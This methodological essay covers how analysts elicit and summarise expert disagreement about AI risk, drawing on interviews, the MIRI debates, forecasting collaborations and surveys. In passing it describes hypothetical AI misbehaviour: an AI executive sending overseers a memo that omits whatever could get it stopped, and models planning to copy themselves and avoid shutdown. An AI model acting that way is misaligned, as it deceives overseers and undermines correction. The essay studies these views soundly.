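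The questions changed gradually as participants gave feedback, which presumably improved them but makes it harder to compare the first interviews with the last. The interviews also began in the month OpenAI released GPT-4 and continued for almost a year. If later participants sounded more worried, the cause might have been the new wording, the new models or differences between the participants.

A reader of the study also questioned its choice of participants. Most seemed to work for leading AI companies, for Open Philanthropy (a large funder of AI safety work) or for groups close to it, and the reader thought such people were more optimistic than staff at organisations such as MIRI. The list also seemed to favour technical researchers. Another reader pointed out that McLean had already said the sample wasn't necessarily representative. McLean had approached several people at MIRI, but none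 was available. Many participants criticised MIRI in their interviews. A third reader doubted that the idea of a representative sample made sense here, and suggested that such projects choose participants by judgement and say so.

The third reader seems right, because nobody has a list of AI safety experts to sample from. Seventeen varied people can show which views exist and how their holders defend them, but not how common those views are. Because nobody from MIRI took part, the study contains several criticisms of a worldview but no one who holds it. Combining the answers also hid a division. One reader noticed that the list of the community's mistakes fell into two opposing halves. Some participants thought that AI safety researchers had been too theoretical and extreme, and others that they had been too close to the leading companies.

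None of the standard questions asked what would change the participant's mind. Some answers come close. For example, Adam Gleave said a key uncertainty about whether language models would reach human level was whether a model trained on short tasks can learn to do long ones. According to McLean's account, if it can, language models might eventually reach human level at any task. This concerns what AI will be able to do, so an interviewer would still have to ask Gleave whether it would change his view of the danger. The interviews are also dated, since they took place when GPT-4 was state of the art and several participants relied on what models couldn't do then.

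### When the interviewer supplies the argument

In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (2022), Vael Gates describes interviews with a very different group, 97 AI researchers of whom only about four in ten had heard of AI alignment. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and took place in February or March 2022. Gates found 92 of the researchers through papers submitted to two large machine learning conferences and the other five through recommendations.

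Early on, Gates asked interviewees what excited and worried them most about AI. Later, Gates described a decade of rapid progress and asked whether it would eventually produce systems that could do every human job, including a chief executive's. Gates then gave two arguments for concern. The first was that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates used the example of an AI chief executive that has to maximise profit without exploiting anyone, when nobody knows how to express such instructions mathematically. The second was that such systems will have reason to stop people from switching them off. For example, the AI executive might send its overseers a one-page memo that leaves out whatever could lead them to stop it. After each argument, Gates asked interviewees what they thought.

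Someone other than Gates tagged most of the transcripts with common responses, and Gates corrected some of the tags without checking them all. To simplify the results, the analysis counted anyone who ever called an argument valid as having accepted it. By this rule, 55 of the 95 people who responded to the first argument accepted it. But 58 of the 95 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both. If the analysis had instead counted anyone who ever called the argument invalid as having rejected it, at most 37 people, a minority, would have accepted it.

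Some of the 18 or more people who said both may have accepted the argument only for some systems. Others may have changed their minds as Gates answered their objections, or may have been polite to someone who plainly cared about the subject. The tags don't distinguish between these cases, though a reader of the transcripts often could.

When someone agrees with an argument they have just heard, it shows how they respond to that argument, in that wording, from that interviewer, but not that they already believed it. Of the 55 who accepted the first argument, about 30 had never heard of AI alignment. Some of them may have had the same worry under another name, but an analyst who wrote that they "are concerned about alignment" would be describing a belief they may have formed during the interview. The answers to the early question about worries are better evidence of what people already believed,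 because anyone who mentioned losing control of AI at that point had thought of it without Gates's help.

The subjects' reasons for disagreeing are also more informative than their verdicts, because Gates didn't supply the reasons. Some expected tests to catch problems before anyone used a system in the real world. Others replied that people have alignment problems too, or that nobody would give an AI such a badly designed objective. An analyst could follow up on each of these premises.

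The interviews also changed some of the beliefs they were meant to measure. When Gates asked subjects whether they had changed their minds on anything during the interview, 24 out of 58 said yes. Gates says this share is inflated because people who seemed unpersuaded were less likely to be asked. Five or six months later, 42 of the 82 people who answered an email said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. This suited Gates, who wanted to interest researchers in alignment, but it would be a problem for an analyst trying to record what machine learning researchers thought in early 2022.

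Gates also affected the results by tending not to ask people who rejected the arguments whether they would work on alignment, so as not to annoy them. Among subjects who answered the question, 12 of the 37 who accepted the first argument (32%) were interested in alignment research or already doing it, as were 4 of the 13 who didn't accept it (31%). Among all subjects, the figures were 12 of 55 (22%) and 4 of 40 (10%), a gap that arose because Gates had put the question less often to people who rejected the arguments.

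### Researchers questioning one another

From September to November 2021, Yudkowsky debated the difficulty of alignment with several other researchers in chatrooms that MIRI set up. MIRI published the logs almost unedited. In these debates, the person asking the questions was an expert with a stake in the answers.

In the first log, Ngo and Yudkowsky made quick progress on one point. Ngo suggested that people could build AI systems that understand the world better than humans do but are much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Yudkowsky thought this was unlikely to last as systems became more capable. When Ngo asked whether a superhuman mathematician could be safe, Yudkowsky said his theory didn't rule it out, though an outsider might have expected them to disagree about this. He added that if proving theorems could save the world, building such a machine would immediately become the obvious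 thing to work on.

Yudkowsky believes that whoever builds the first very powerful AI will have to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building one that destroys the world. He could think of no such act that needed only mathematics. Ngo proposed having the AI do alignment research. Yudkowsky replied that this would require it to think about AI design and human psychology, which he considered far more dangerous than proving theorems, and Ngo said that this seemed to be a crux for him. Later that day, Yudkowsky described a similar crux of his own, which was whether people can save the world by doing less dangerous things with AI.

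This looks very much like a double crux, but they didn't pursue it. Ngo said his ideas about pivotal acts weren't very specific, and they moved on to how minds work. The moderator, Nate Soares of MIRI, had also proposed a crux, the claim that any system capable of a pivotal act would by default try to steer the future. Ngo accepted this claim for alignment research and perhaps some other pivotal acts, but not for all. If Soares had written a summary alone, he might have attributed the broader claim to Ngo.

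Ngo and Yudkowsky understood each other less well than the pace of their conversation suggests. When Ngo asked Yudkowsky to summarise Ngo's position, Yudkowsky answered, "I'm not sure I could summarize your position in a non-straw way." Yudkowsky asked Ngo to predict his reasons for thinking that an AI doing science would be more dangerous than one doing mathematics. Ngo got two of the three reasons roughly right but missed that scientists have to plan experiments.

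Ngo then needed three attempts to write one sentence of his summary that Yudkowsky would accept. He first had Yudkowsky saying that alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that this amounted to giving up, and Ngo changed it to say that they will be very far from adequate. Yudkowsky objected to "will" again, because he was describing where people were heading and not what was bound to happen. He accepted the sentence once Ngo added "on our current trajectory". Ngo is an expert, had just spent hours talking to Yudkowsky and was trying to be fair, but he still left out the condition twice. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), the last log in the series, begins with another participant's summary of the same debate, which that participant also later revised.

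In a note at the top of the first log, Yudkowsky asks readers not to summarize him by writing that his "MAIN idea" is this or that. People get stuck in different places, he says, and his replies depend heavily on where he thinks the other person is stuck. He would prefer that readers report what he did ("Eliezer replied that...") rather than guess at what is in his mind ("Eliezer thinks the key point is...").

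In an interview, a subject may spend forty minutes on one premise because the interviewer doubts it, and two minutes on another that most of their worldview depends on. Counting minutes or mentions would then measure the interviewer's doubts, so analysts who want to know which premise matters most to the subject have to ask.

Ngo had spent much of the debate probing Yudkowsky's position, so in late September he wrote up his own in a separate document, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. Yudkowsky had arrived with guesses about where Ngo would get stuck, and used some of his early answers to address them. He later noticed that this made him look evasive, and thought the debate would have gone better if both had stated their positions before asking questions.

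The conversations with Christiano were tenser. They began in a chatroom, where Yudkowsky commented live on Christiano's essay about how fast AI will take off while Christiano was present. Yudkowsky called one of its phrasings "disingenuous", arguing that people with Christiano's view also expect AI to have a large impact compared with 2021. Christiano later told him that he found this reading condescending and frustrating. He also said that by then he mostly knew Yudkowsky's position and doubted that more argument was worth the time.

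Christiano preferred to look for predictions on which he and Yudkowsky differed, and after a long search they found one. Christiano gave an AI about an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* records that an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 in July 2025, enough for gold. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but the result is little evidence about whether AI will take off suddenly. Christiano had written in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable not to update much either way. The question had the same weakness as Ana and Ben's study of deception, because Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about it but their larger conclusions didn't depend on it.

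### From open questions to specific ones

In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a follow-up to these debates, Yudkowsky told Scott Alexander that they had been "very much winging it" with the format. Alexander had brought a list of questions and worked through it. An analyst should do the same, and the order of the list matters. Here is one that would suit an hour with an alignment researcher:

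1. "What do you expect to happen with AI, and what worries you about it, if anything?"
2. "Why do you expect that?" The interviewer repeats this until the subject has no more reasons to give.
3. "You said 'aligned'. Can you describe a system that would count and one that wouldn't?"
4. "Is that what you think will happen, or what would happen if nobody did anything more about it?"
5. "Which of your reasons matters most? If it turned out to be wrong, what would you conclude?"
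6. "What could you learn in the next two years that would change your mind?"
7. "Suppose a study found that models never deceive their testers. Would you still expect a catastrophe? And if it found that they often do?"
8. "Some people argue that governments will step in before AI becomes dangerous. What do you make of that?"
9. "Is this your own view, or have you adjusted it because of what other people think?"

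Questions that introduce ideas come later because once an interviewer has mentioned deception, nobody can tell whether the subject would have brought it up. CFAR advises people to write down their own cruxes before hearing their partner's for much the same reason. The sixth question therefore asks for a crux before the seventh suggests one, and the interviewer raises other people's arguments only after recording the subject's own reasons. The last question could come earlier, but asking about other people's views might lead the subject to adjust their answers.

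The analyst should also record which question each claim answered. Raising deception unprompted is different from agreeing, when asked, that it is a risk, but a summary that says a researcher is worried about deception could describe either.

If an interviewer asked only open questions, each subject would talk about different things and nobody could tell what their silence on a topic meant, which is McLean's problem with counts. So the specific questions are still necessary, and every subject should get the same ones, including those who seem bored or hostile. With transcripts of the whole hour, an analyst can use the first half to find out what each person thinks about unprompted and the second half to compare people. If time runs short, it is better to cut the eighth question than the second, because an analyst can email someone an argument afterwards but can't get unprompted answers once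 they have heard it.

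## Asking for probabilities and running adversarial collaborations

Two researchers may both say they are "very worried" about AI when one means a 5% chance of extinction and the other a 50% chance of mass unemployment. In structured elicitation, the analyst defines an event, sets a date and asks every subject for a probability. If one then says 5% and the other 50%, they disagree about the same event, and the analyst can see by how much.

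This works only if the definitions are very precise. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked 22 people how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. AI counted as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believed the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without advances in AI after 2022.

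Some people reject such a definition. A reader called Ryan, commenting on *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post summarising the study, wrote that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI. He thought AI systems could take control of the world while the economy boomed and some people stayed alive. If he gave existential catastrophe from AI a 40% chance (an invented figure), he would have to answer 10%, and in a table of results he would look half as worried as someone who answered 20%.

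The institute replied that it had tried to write a broader definition but couldn't find satisfactory rules for deciding when humanity had lost its long-term potential. It had also asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, and the gap between the groups was still large, at 32% against 1%. This suggests the disagreement doesn't depend on whether a few people survive. The result doesn't answer Ryan, though, because in several of his scenarios the AI systems never kill large numbers of people.

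An analyst who keeps only the number loses the subject's objection and the forecast they would rather have given. But if subjects each choose their own definition, as some of McLean's interview participants in effect did, their answers are hard to compare. It is better to ask each subject for one forecast under a shared definition and another under their own, and to record the objection next to them.

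### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration that grew out of a 2022 tournament. In the tournament, AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events) had failed to persuade each other about the risk of extinction. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't spent long enough on the arguments, and the collaboration tested this.

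They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven "concerned" participants whom they expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them.

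For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each of them also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the best of these into 33 questions that took ten minutes each to forecast and four that took about an hour each.

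The groups ended almost as far apart as they began. The median sceptic's forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of the public and political response to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to react. One sceptic doubled their forecast simply because most other people's were higher.

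Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: the groups hadn't engaged with each other's arguments, they expected different things to happen by 2030, they expected different things to happen after that, or they disagreed about matters beyond AI.

They call the evidence against the first explanation "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right. Both groups worked for many hours and could summarise each other's arguments well. But the organisers had chosen the sceptics partly for their low forecasts, so these sceptics were probably harder to persuade than most superforecasters. The concerned participants also spent less than half as long on the project as the sceptics, who had extra reading on the case for concern and three question sessions with AI risk experts.

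### Measuring how much a crux matters

To test whether expectations about 2030 explained the gap, Rosenberg and colleagues compared cruxes by their *value of information*, which weights each possible change of mind by how likely the person thinks it is. A sceptic might become much more worried if AI killed 100,000 people, but if she is almost certain that this won't happen by 2030, she expects to learn very little from waiting to see.

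Suppose a researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 25% chance that testers will find a certain dangerous ability in AI models by 2030, and says that her forecast would then rise to 35%. If they don't find it, her forecast has to fall to 15%, because the two possibilities must average out to her present view:

0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 15% = 20%

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the "no" forecasts in this way instead of asking for them. An analyst should therefore mark them as inferred.

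The researcher has a 25% chance of moving by 15 points and a 75% chance of moving by 5, so on average she will move by 7.5 points. Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic scale instead of points. If *p* is the old forecast and *q* the new one, the size of the change is

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* × log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

This is how much better she would expect to score with *q* than with *p*, if *q* were right, under a common rule for grading forecasts. With logarithms to base 10, the move from 20% to 35% comes to 0.0264 and the move from 20% to 15% to 0.0036. The value of information is their weighted average:

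0.25 × 0.0264 + 0.75 × 0.0036 = 0.0093

Someone who gives the catastrophe a 20% probability can expect to learn at most 0.217, which is what they would get from finding out for certain whether it will happen. Her question is therefore worth about 4.3% of that maximum.

Dividing a question's value by the most a person could learn can change which questions look important. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic scale partly because they think a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But the second rise still counts almost nine times as much as the first on that scale. The first counts for more only after the division, because someone at 0.1% is already nearly certain and has little left to learn.

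*Value of discrimination* measures how much closer two people expect to be once they know the answer to a question. Rosenberg and colleagues measure the current disagreement by adding D in both directions between the two forecasts, then subtract the expected disagreement after the answer is known. A positive result means the question should bring the two people closer, and a negative one means it should drive them apart.

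Their main example is whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The table gives the forecasts of one sceptic and one concerned participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | Gap on the log scale |
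|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.49 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.70 |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.40 |

Blake gave "yes" a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of about 22%. Weighting the possible answers by that probability gives an expected gap of about 0.47 on the log scale, roughly 5% smaller than now. This was the typical result across all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, and is the basis for the study's headline finding that one of the top cruxes would close about 5% of the gap.

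Rosenberg and colleagues also report that the gap narrowed by 1.22 percentage points, but they seem to have calculated this by applying the percentage narrowing on the log scale to the gap in points. Averaging the gaps in points directly gives a narrowing of about one point.

An answer of no would bring Blake and Yael closer to agreement, because Yael would worry less, but an answer of yes would move them further apart.

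### What would change each group's mind

The two groups found different questions informative. The table lists some of these questions, all about events by 2030, and shows how informative each was to the median member of each group, as a share of the most that person could learn.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Will at least three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their estimate of the risk? | 2.43% | 0.00% |
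| Will two major powers be officially at war for at least a year? | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Will a theoretical solution to alignment win wide agreement? | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Will METR or a similar group find the dangerous abilities? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Will top superforecasters think a technology able to cause extinction is at least 90% likely by 2100? | 0.00% | 0.45% |

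Each group's most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. If people whose reasoning you trust have become much more worried by 2030, they have probably seen something that would worry you too, so Rosenberg and colleagues don't think this result is mainly deference. The question about alignment researchers would widen the disagreement between the typical pair of sceptic and concerned participant. If those researchers didn't become less worried, concerned participants would become more worried, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their forecasts either way.

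According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the groups' top cruxes don't overlap apart from this interest in their own peers. That is true when questions are ranked by raw value of information. When they are ranked by share of the maximum, the METR question comes second for the sceptics and is in the concerned group's top five. So the groups may have more in common than the report suggests, and the METR question is a good candidate for a shared crux.

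Several popular topics were poor cruxes. The median member of each group wouldn't change their forecast at all if the US economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before release. Sometimes the problem was the wording of the question. Both groups cared about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like resources and self-preservation. But neither group found it informative to ask whether four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate it. One concerned participant thought that would be easy to do.

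The forecasts weren't very stable. Participants answered the METR question twice, with slightly different wording, once in about ten minutes and once in about an hour. The median sceptic's forecast after a "yes" was 0.25% in the quick version and 1% in the longer one. The question's value to the sceptics rose from 0.05% of the maximum to 0.90%. Another question was about two AI disasters within three years, the second much worse than the first. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant said they would raise their forecast to 37%. After an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting point, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

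Even a long definition can be read in different ways. On another forum where the Forecasting Research Institute posted its summary, a reader asked what "avoid being shut down" meant in the METR question. It could mean that an AI rents servers from several companies and restarts its copies whenever someone deletes one, or that it breaks into secure private computing clusters, which is much harder. A sceptic who imagined the first and a concerned participant who imagined the second would be forecasting different events, though they would seem to disagree about how alarming a "yes" is.

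People may also mispredict what would change their minds, as they can when they name a crux in an interview. Concerned participants generally said that new AI policies wouldn't change their forecasts much. Yet during the project, one of them lowered their forecast from 60% to 30%, partly because growing public concern had made a slowdown in AI research more likely.

### Why a single question rarely settles a large disagreement

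Consistent forecasters can't expect to change their minds in a particular direction. During a call, one sceptic who had put the risk at a tiny fraction of 1% guessed that events in the next seven years had about an even chance of changing the forecast, and that any change would very probably be upwards. The sceptic then realised that this meant the forecast was probably already too low, and raised it tenfold.

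The same reasoning limits what a sceptic can expect to learn from any question. Someone at 0.1% can give at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 1%, and one in 250 of reaching 25%. If they thought either was more likely, their forecast would already be higher. Yael can't expect to move towards Blake on average either. By her probabilities, the METR question won't narrow the gap in percentage points on average, because the widening after a "yes" cancels the narrowing after a "no". By Blake's probabilities, the gap will narrow by nearly two points on average, because he thinks a "no" is more likely than she does.

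A question can still be a decisive crux if two people disagree sharply about the answer but agree on what it would mean. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused an economic explosion by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. Bob gives the explosion a 44% chance and Alice gives it 1%. Learning whether it happened would resolve almost all of their disagreement.

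The real participants were seldom like Alice and Bob. On the METR question, the groups' median forecasts of a "yes" were 25% and 1%, but even a "yes" would have raised the median sceptic's estimate of the risk only to 1%. The groups also disagreed about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, with medians of 43% and 2%. Ten participants thought such growth would indicate higher risk. Eight thought it would indicate lower risk, because it might show that people could control very powerful AI. Each group contained people with both views, so learning the answer would make some pairs disagree more about the risk.

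Rosenberg and colleagues' third explanation is that much of the gap comes from the groups' different expectations for the longer term, after 2030. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic not until 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and decisions not to use powerful systems widely. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They were closer when asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years.

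The 5% figure is for one question, so events before 2030 could together close more of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how people would react if several surprising things happened together. The effects can't simply be added up, because a world in which METR finds dangerous abilities is probably also one in which AI writes better AI without permission.

### Is it a difference in worldview?

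Rosenberg and colleagues' last explanation is that the groups have different worldviews, which affect more than their views on AI. They found that concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics doubted that such arguments helped much in predicting the future. Sceptics also tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Concerned participants more often started from the fact that many animal species died out after humans arrived.

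A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that trust in long arguments isn't a general difference between the groups unless the concerned group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to.

The best reply came from another reader, who argued that a sceptic can point to the historical record, since nobody has ever built an AI more capable than people at everything, or a technology that could kill everyone. Someone who expects a break with that record has to explain why it will happen, usually in several steps. Concerned participants would then rely on multi-step arguments because of their position on AI, even if they didn't especially like such arguments.

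This answers the charge of special pleading, but it also weakens the claim about worldviews. If the subject forces one side to use long arguments, using them is a result of the disagreement, not an explanation for it. One concerned participant made a related point in the study, saying that sceptics multiply the probabilities of everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and get a small number, while concerned participants do the same with everything that would have to go right for humanity to survive. Both groups distrust long chains of events but disagree about which outcome needs one.

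The 2022 tournament provides some evidence of a broader difference, because experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for every extinction risk they considered, including nuclear weapons and biological threats. But the gap was much larger for AI, and people can be more pessimistic about nuclear war without trusting longer arguments.

The first reply also led to a dispute about who should learn from the result. One commenter argued that if a long argument fails to move careful forecasters after many hours, it is probably weak. Others replied that the organisers had selected these forecasters for their scepticism, and that their good records came from geopolitical questions that were settled within months. Their record is less impressive on at least one question about AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad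 in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but an OpenAI model reached that standard in 2025.

A fair test would give both groups long arguments about questions outside AI that will be settled within a few years. Some of the arguments should have reassuring conclusions, so that analysts don't mistake general pessimism for trust in theory. Until someone does this, an analyst can report that the two groups argued differently about AI, but not that they have different general standards of evidence.

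### Conditional trees

In the adversarial collaboration, participants looked for cruxes by arguing with each other. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe a way to get cruxes from one expert at a time. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change that probability substantially and were at least 10% likely.

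The interviewer could then ask what would matter next if one of those events happened. For example, an expert might say that AI models will probably learn to deceive their testers by 2030, and that if they do, it will matter a great deal whether anyone can detect the deception by 2050. The answers form a tree in which each branch depends on the one before. Unlike a list of cruxes, the tree shows when a question matters to a person only if another question is answered a particular way.

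McCaslin and colleagues turned the interviews into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how much each answer would change their own forecasts. They compared 13 of these with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions about events by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The best question about 2030 was whether AI systems would deprive many people of basic freedoms, for instance by freezing their assets or keeping them from voting, and it scored 3.55% of the maximum. The best popular question, about whether a research effort to align superintelligent AI would succeed, scored 0.28%.

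The comparison is fairly easy to win, because people on forecasting websites don't choose questions for what they reveal about extinction. There were also only eight raters, mostly sceptical superforecasters, so a question that an alignment researcher considers crucial could get a low score because it wouldn't change a sceptic's forecast. Experts seemed to care more than superforecasters about whether anyone had aligned advanced AI, while both groups found concrete harms informative. The tree from a researcher's own interview is more useful than the final ranking for understanding that researcher.

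The method takes a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future. Their probabilities also can't be compared directly with those from the adversarial collaboration. McCaslin and colleagues counted AI as causing extinction if it helped to reduce the population to fewer than 5,000 people, whereas the adversarial collaboration also counted a collapse that lasted a million years but left a much larger population.

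### Using AI to organise a dispute

Moderators in the adversarial collaboration spent about 35 hours on video calls alone. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that language models could take over some of this work in a dispute between psychologists. People looking at a display of faces tend to overestimate the percentage that belong to a minority. The two camps disagreed about whether viewers overestimate it even more when the group is also a minority in the viewers' own community.

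The models extracted and organised the competing claims, identified the central disagreements and proposed experiments. The researchers then refined the proposals into two experiments and registered their plans before collecting data. They varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the participants' communities. People overestimated the size of the minority in the displays, and did so more when it was also a minority where they lived. After seeing the results, the two camps differed less in their confidence in the main hypotheses.

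So the camps accepted evidence from experiments that people had revised and carried out, not a model's verdict on who was right. Mellers and colleagues suggest that an AI can also make the process seem fairer by acting as an impartial observer. They didn't compare their procedure with an adversarial collaboration without AI, so it is unclear how much the models helped.

The psychologists could answer their question with an experiment, but the participants in the AI study had eight weeks of discussion and little new evidence about what AI would do by 2100. Alignment researchers do have narrower disputes they could test, such as whether a safety method that works on one model still works on a more capable one. Two of them could agree on the experiment in advance and write down how each possible result would change their forecasts, though they might accept the result and still disagree almost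 as much about 2100.

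## How the analyst's questions and categories shape the disagreements found

The organisers of the adversarial collaboration on AI risk chose existential catastrophe by 2100 as the outcome to forecast. The final median forecast was 20% among concerned participants and 0.12% among sceptics. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked both groups how likely AI was to cause severe harm within the next thousand years, counting extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being as severe harm. The median was 40% among concerned participants and 30% among sceptics.

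Both pairs of numbers are accurate, and an analyst could honestly base a summary on either. A summary of the 2100 question would make the groups look very far apart, while a summary of the thousand-year question would make them seem to hardly disagree. An analyst can change a result just as much by how they word a question, split up an argument, define the camps or sort the texts.

### Horizon and outcome

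The thousand-year question differs from the 2100 question in both horizon and outcome, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed to the difference in answers. Counting more deaths doesn't seem to explain it alone, because the groups stayed far apart on whether AI would kill more than 60% of people. The horizon probably matters more, because the concerned participants put most of their probability before 2100 and the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years.

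The horizon can't explain everything either. Suppose a sceptic gives the wider set of harms a 30% chance over a thousand years and thinks the risk is the same every year. For the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, that works out at

1 − 0.7^(77/1000) ≈ 2.7%

This figure is over twenty times 0.12%. To give both answers, the sceptic has to think the risk is lower this century than in later ones, or that most harms would fall short of an existential catastrophe. Either is plausible, since the typical sceptic expected AI to take centuries to displace humans.

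The narrow gap between 40% and 30% may also hide disagreements, since one group could have had extinction in mind and the other widespread misery. The groups could also differ about what to do now, because someone who expects the trouble around 2700 can leave most of the work to people who will know far more about AI. But the answers to the thousand-year question do show that the sceptics didn't consider AI harmless. Many of them regarded even their forecasts of existential catastrophe as worryingly high.

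An analyst can avoid most of this confusion by stating the outcome and the year, as in "they disagree about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100". The vaguer "they disagree about whether AI is dangerous" is arguably false.

### Wording

The best-known example of a wording effect comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers given in October 2023 by 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Most were machine learning authors, and few worked on alignment. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

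Some respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, regardless of adoption. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines reaching this point by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

This is odd because jobs consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better than people, they can do everything a surgeon does, so full automation of occupations should come no later than full automation of tasks. Yet in 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents predicted it would come more than sixty years later. The gap was much smaller for the earliest plausible dates. In 2023, respondents gave a 10% chance of full automation by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations.

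Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupations question, people had already estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that people may think of jobs, but not tasks, as involving physical work, or may have estimated when automation would be adopted, despite being told not to. The later date may be the better considered one if respondents gave it because they had thought about real jobs, but if they were estimating adoption, they answered a different question. An interviewer could ask them which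 they did, but a survey analyst has only the two dates.

The form of the answer also matters. Half of the respondents were given years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The other half were given probabilities and gave years. For tasks, respondents who gave probabilities put the 50% chance 34 years away, while those who gave years put it 17 years away. The 2047 date combines the answers from both halves.

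The analyst still has choices to make after the answers are in. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting a curve to each person's three answers and merging the curves both take judgement. The year 2116 was 93 years away, well beyond the furthest year people usually gave probabilities for, so for half of the respondents that part of the curve was probably an extrapolation.

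Other surveys use different definitions, sometimes under the same name. Zhang and colleagues' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers about "human-level machine intelligence", which shares its initials with the "high-level machine intelligence" of the AI Impacts survey. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel about another milestone for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

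| Survey | What AI has to do | Middle forecast |
|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023, tasks | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023, occupations | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, experts | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100 | 2050 |

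An analyst who put 2047 next to 2050 might conclude that experts grew slightly more cautious between 2023 and 2026. But the milestones, the panels and the methods all differ, so the comparison shows almost nothing about whether anyone changed their mind. (AI Impacts ran its own survey again in 2024, but hadn't published the results by October 2025.)

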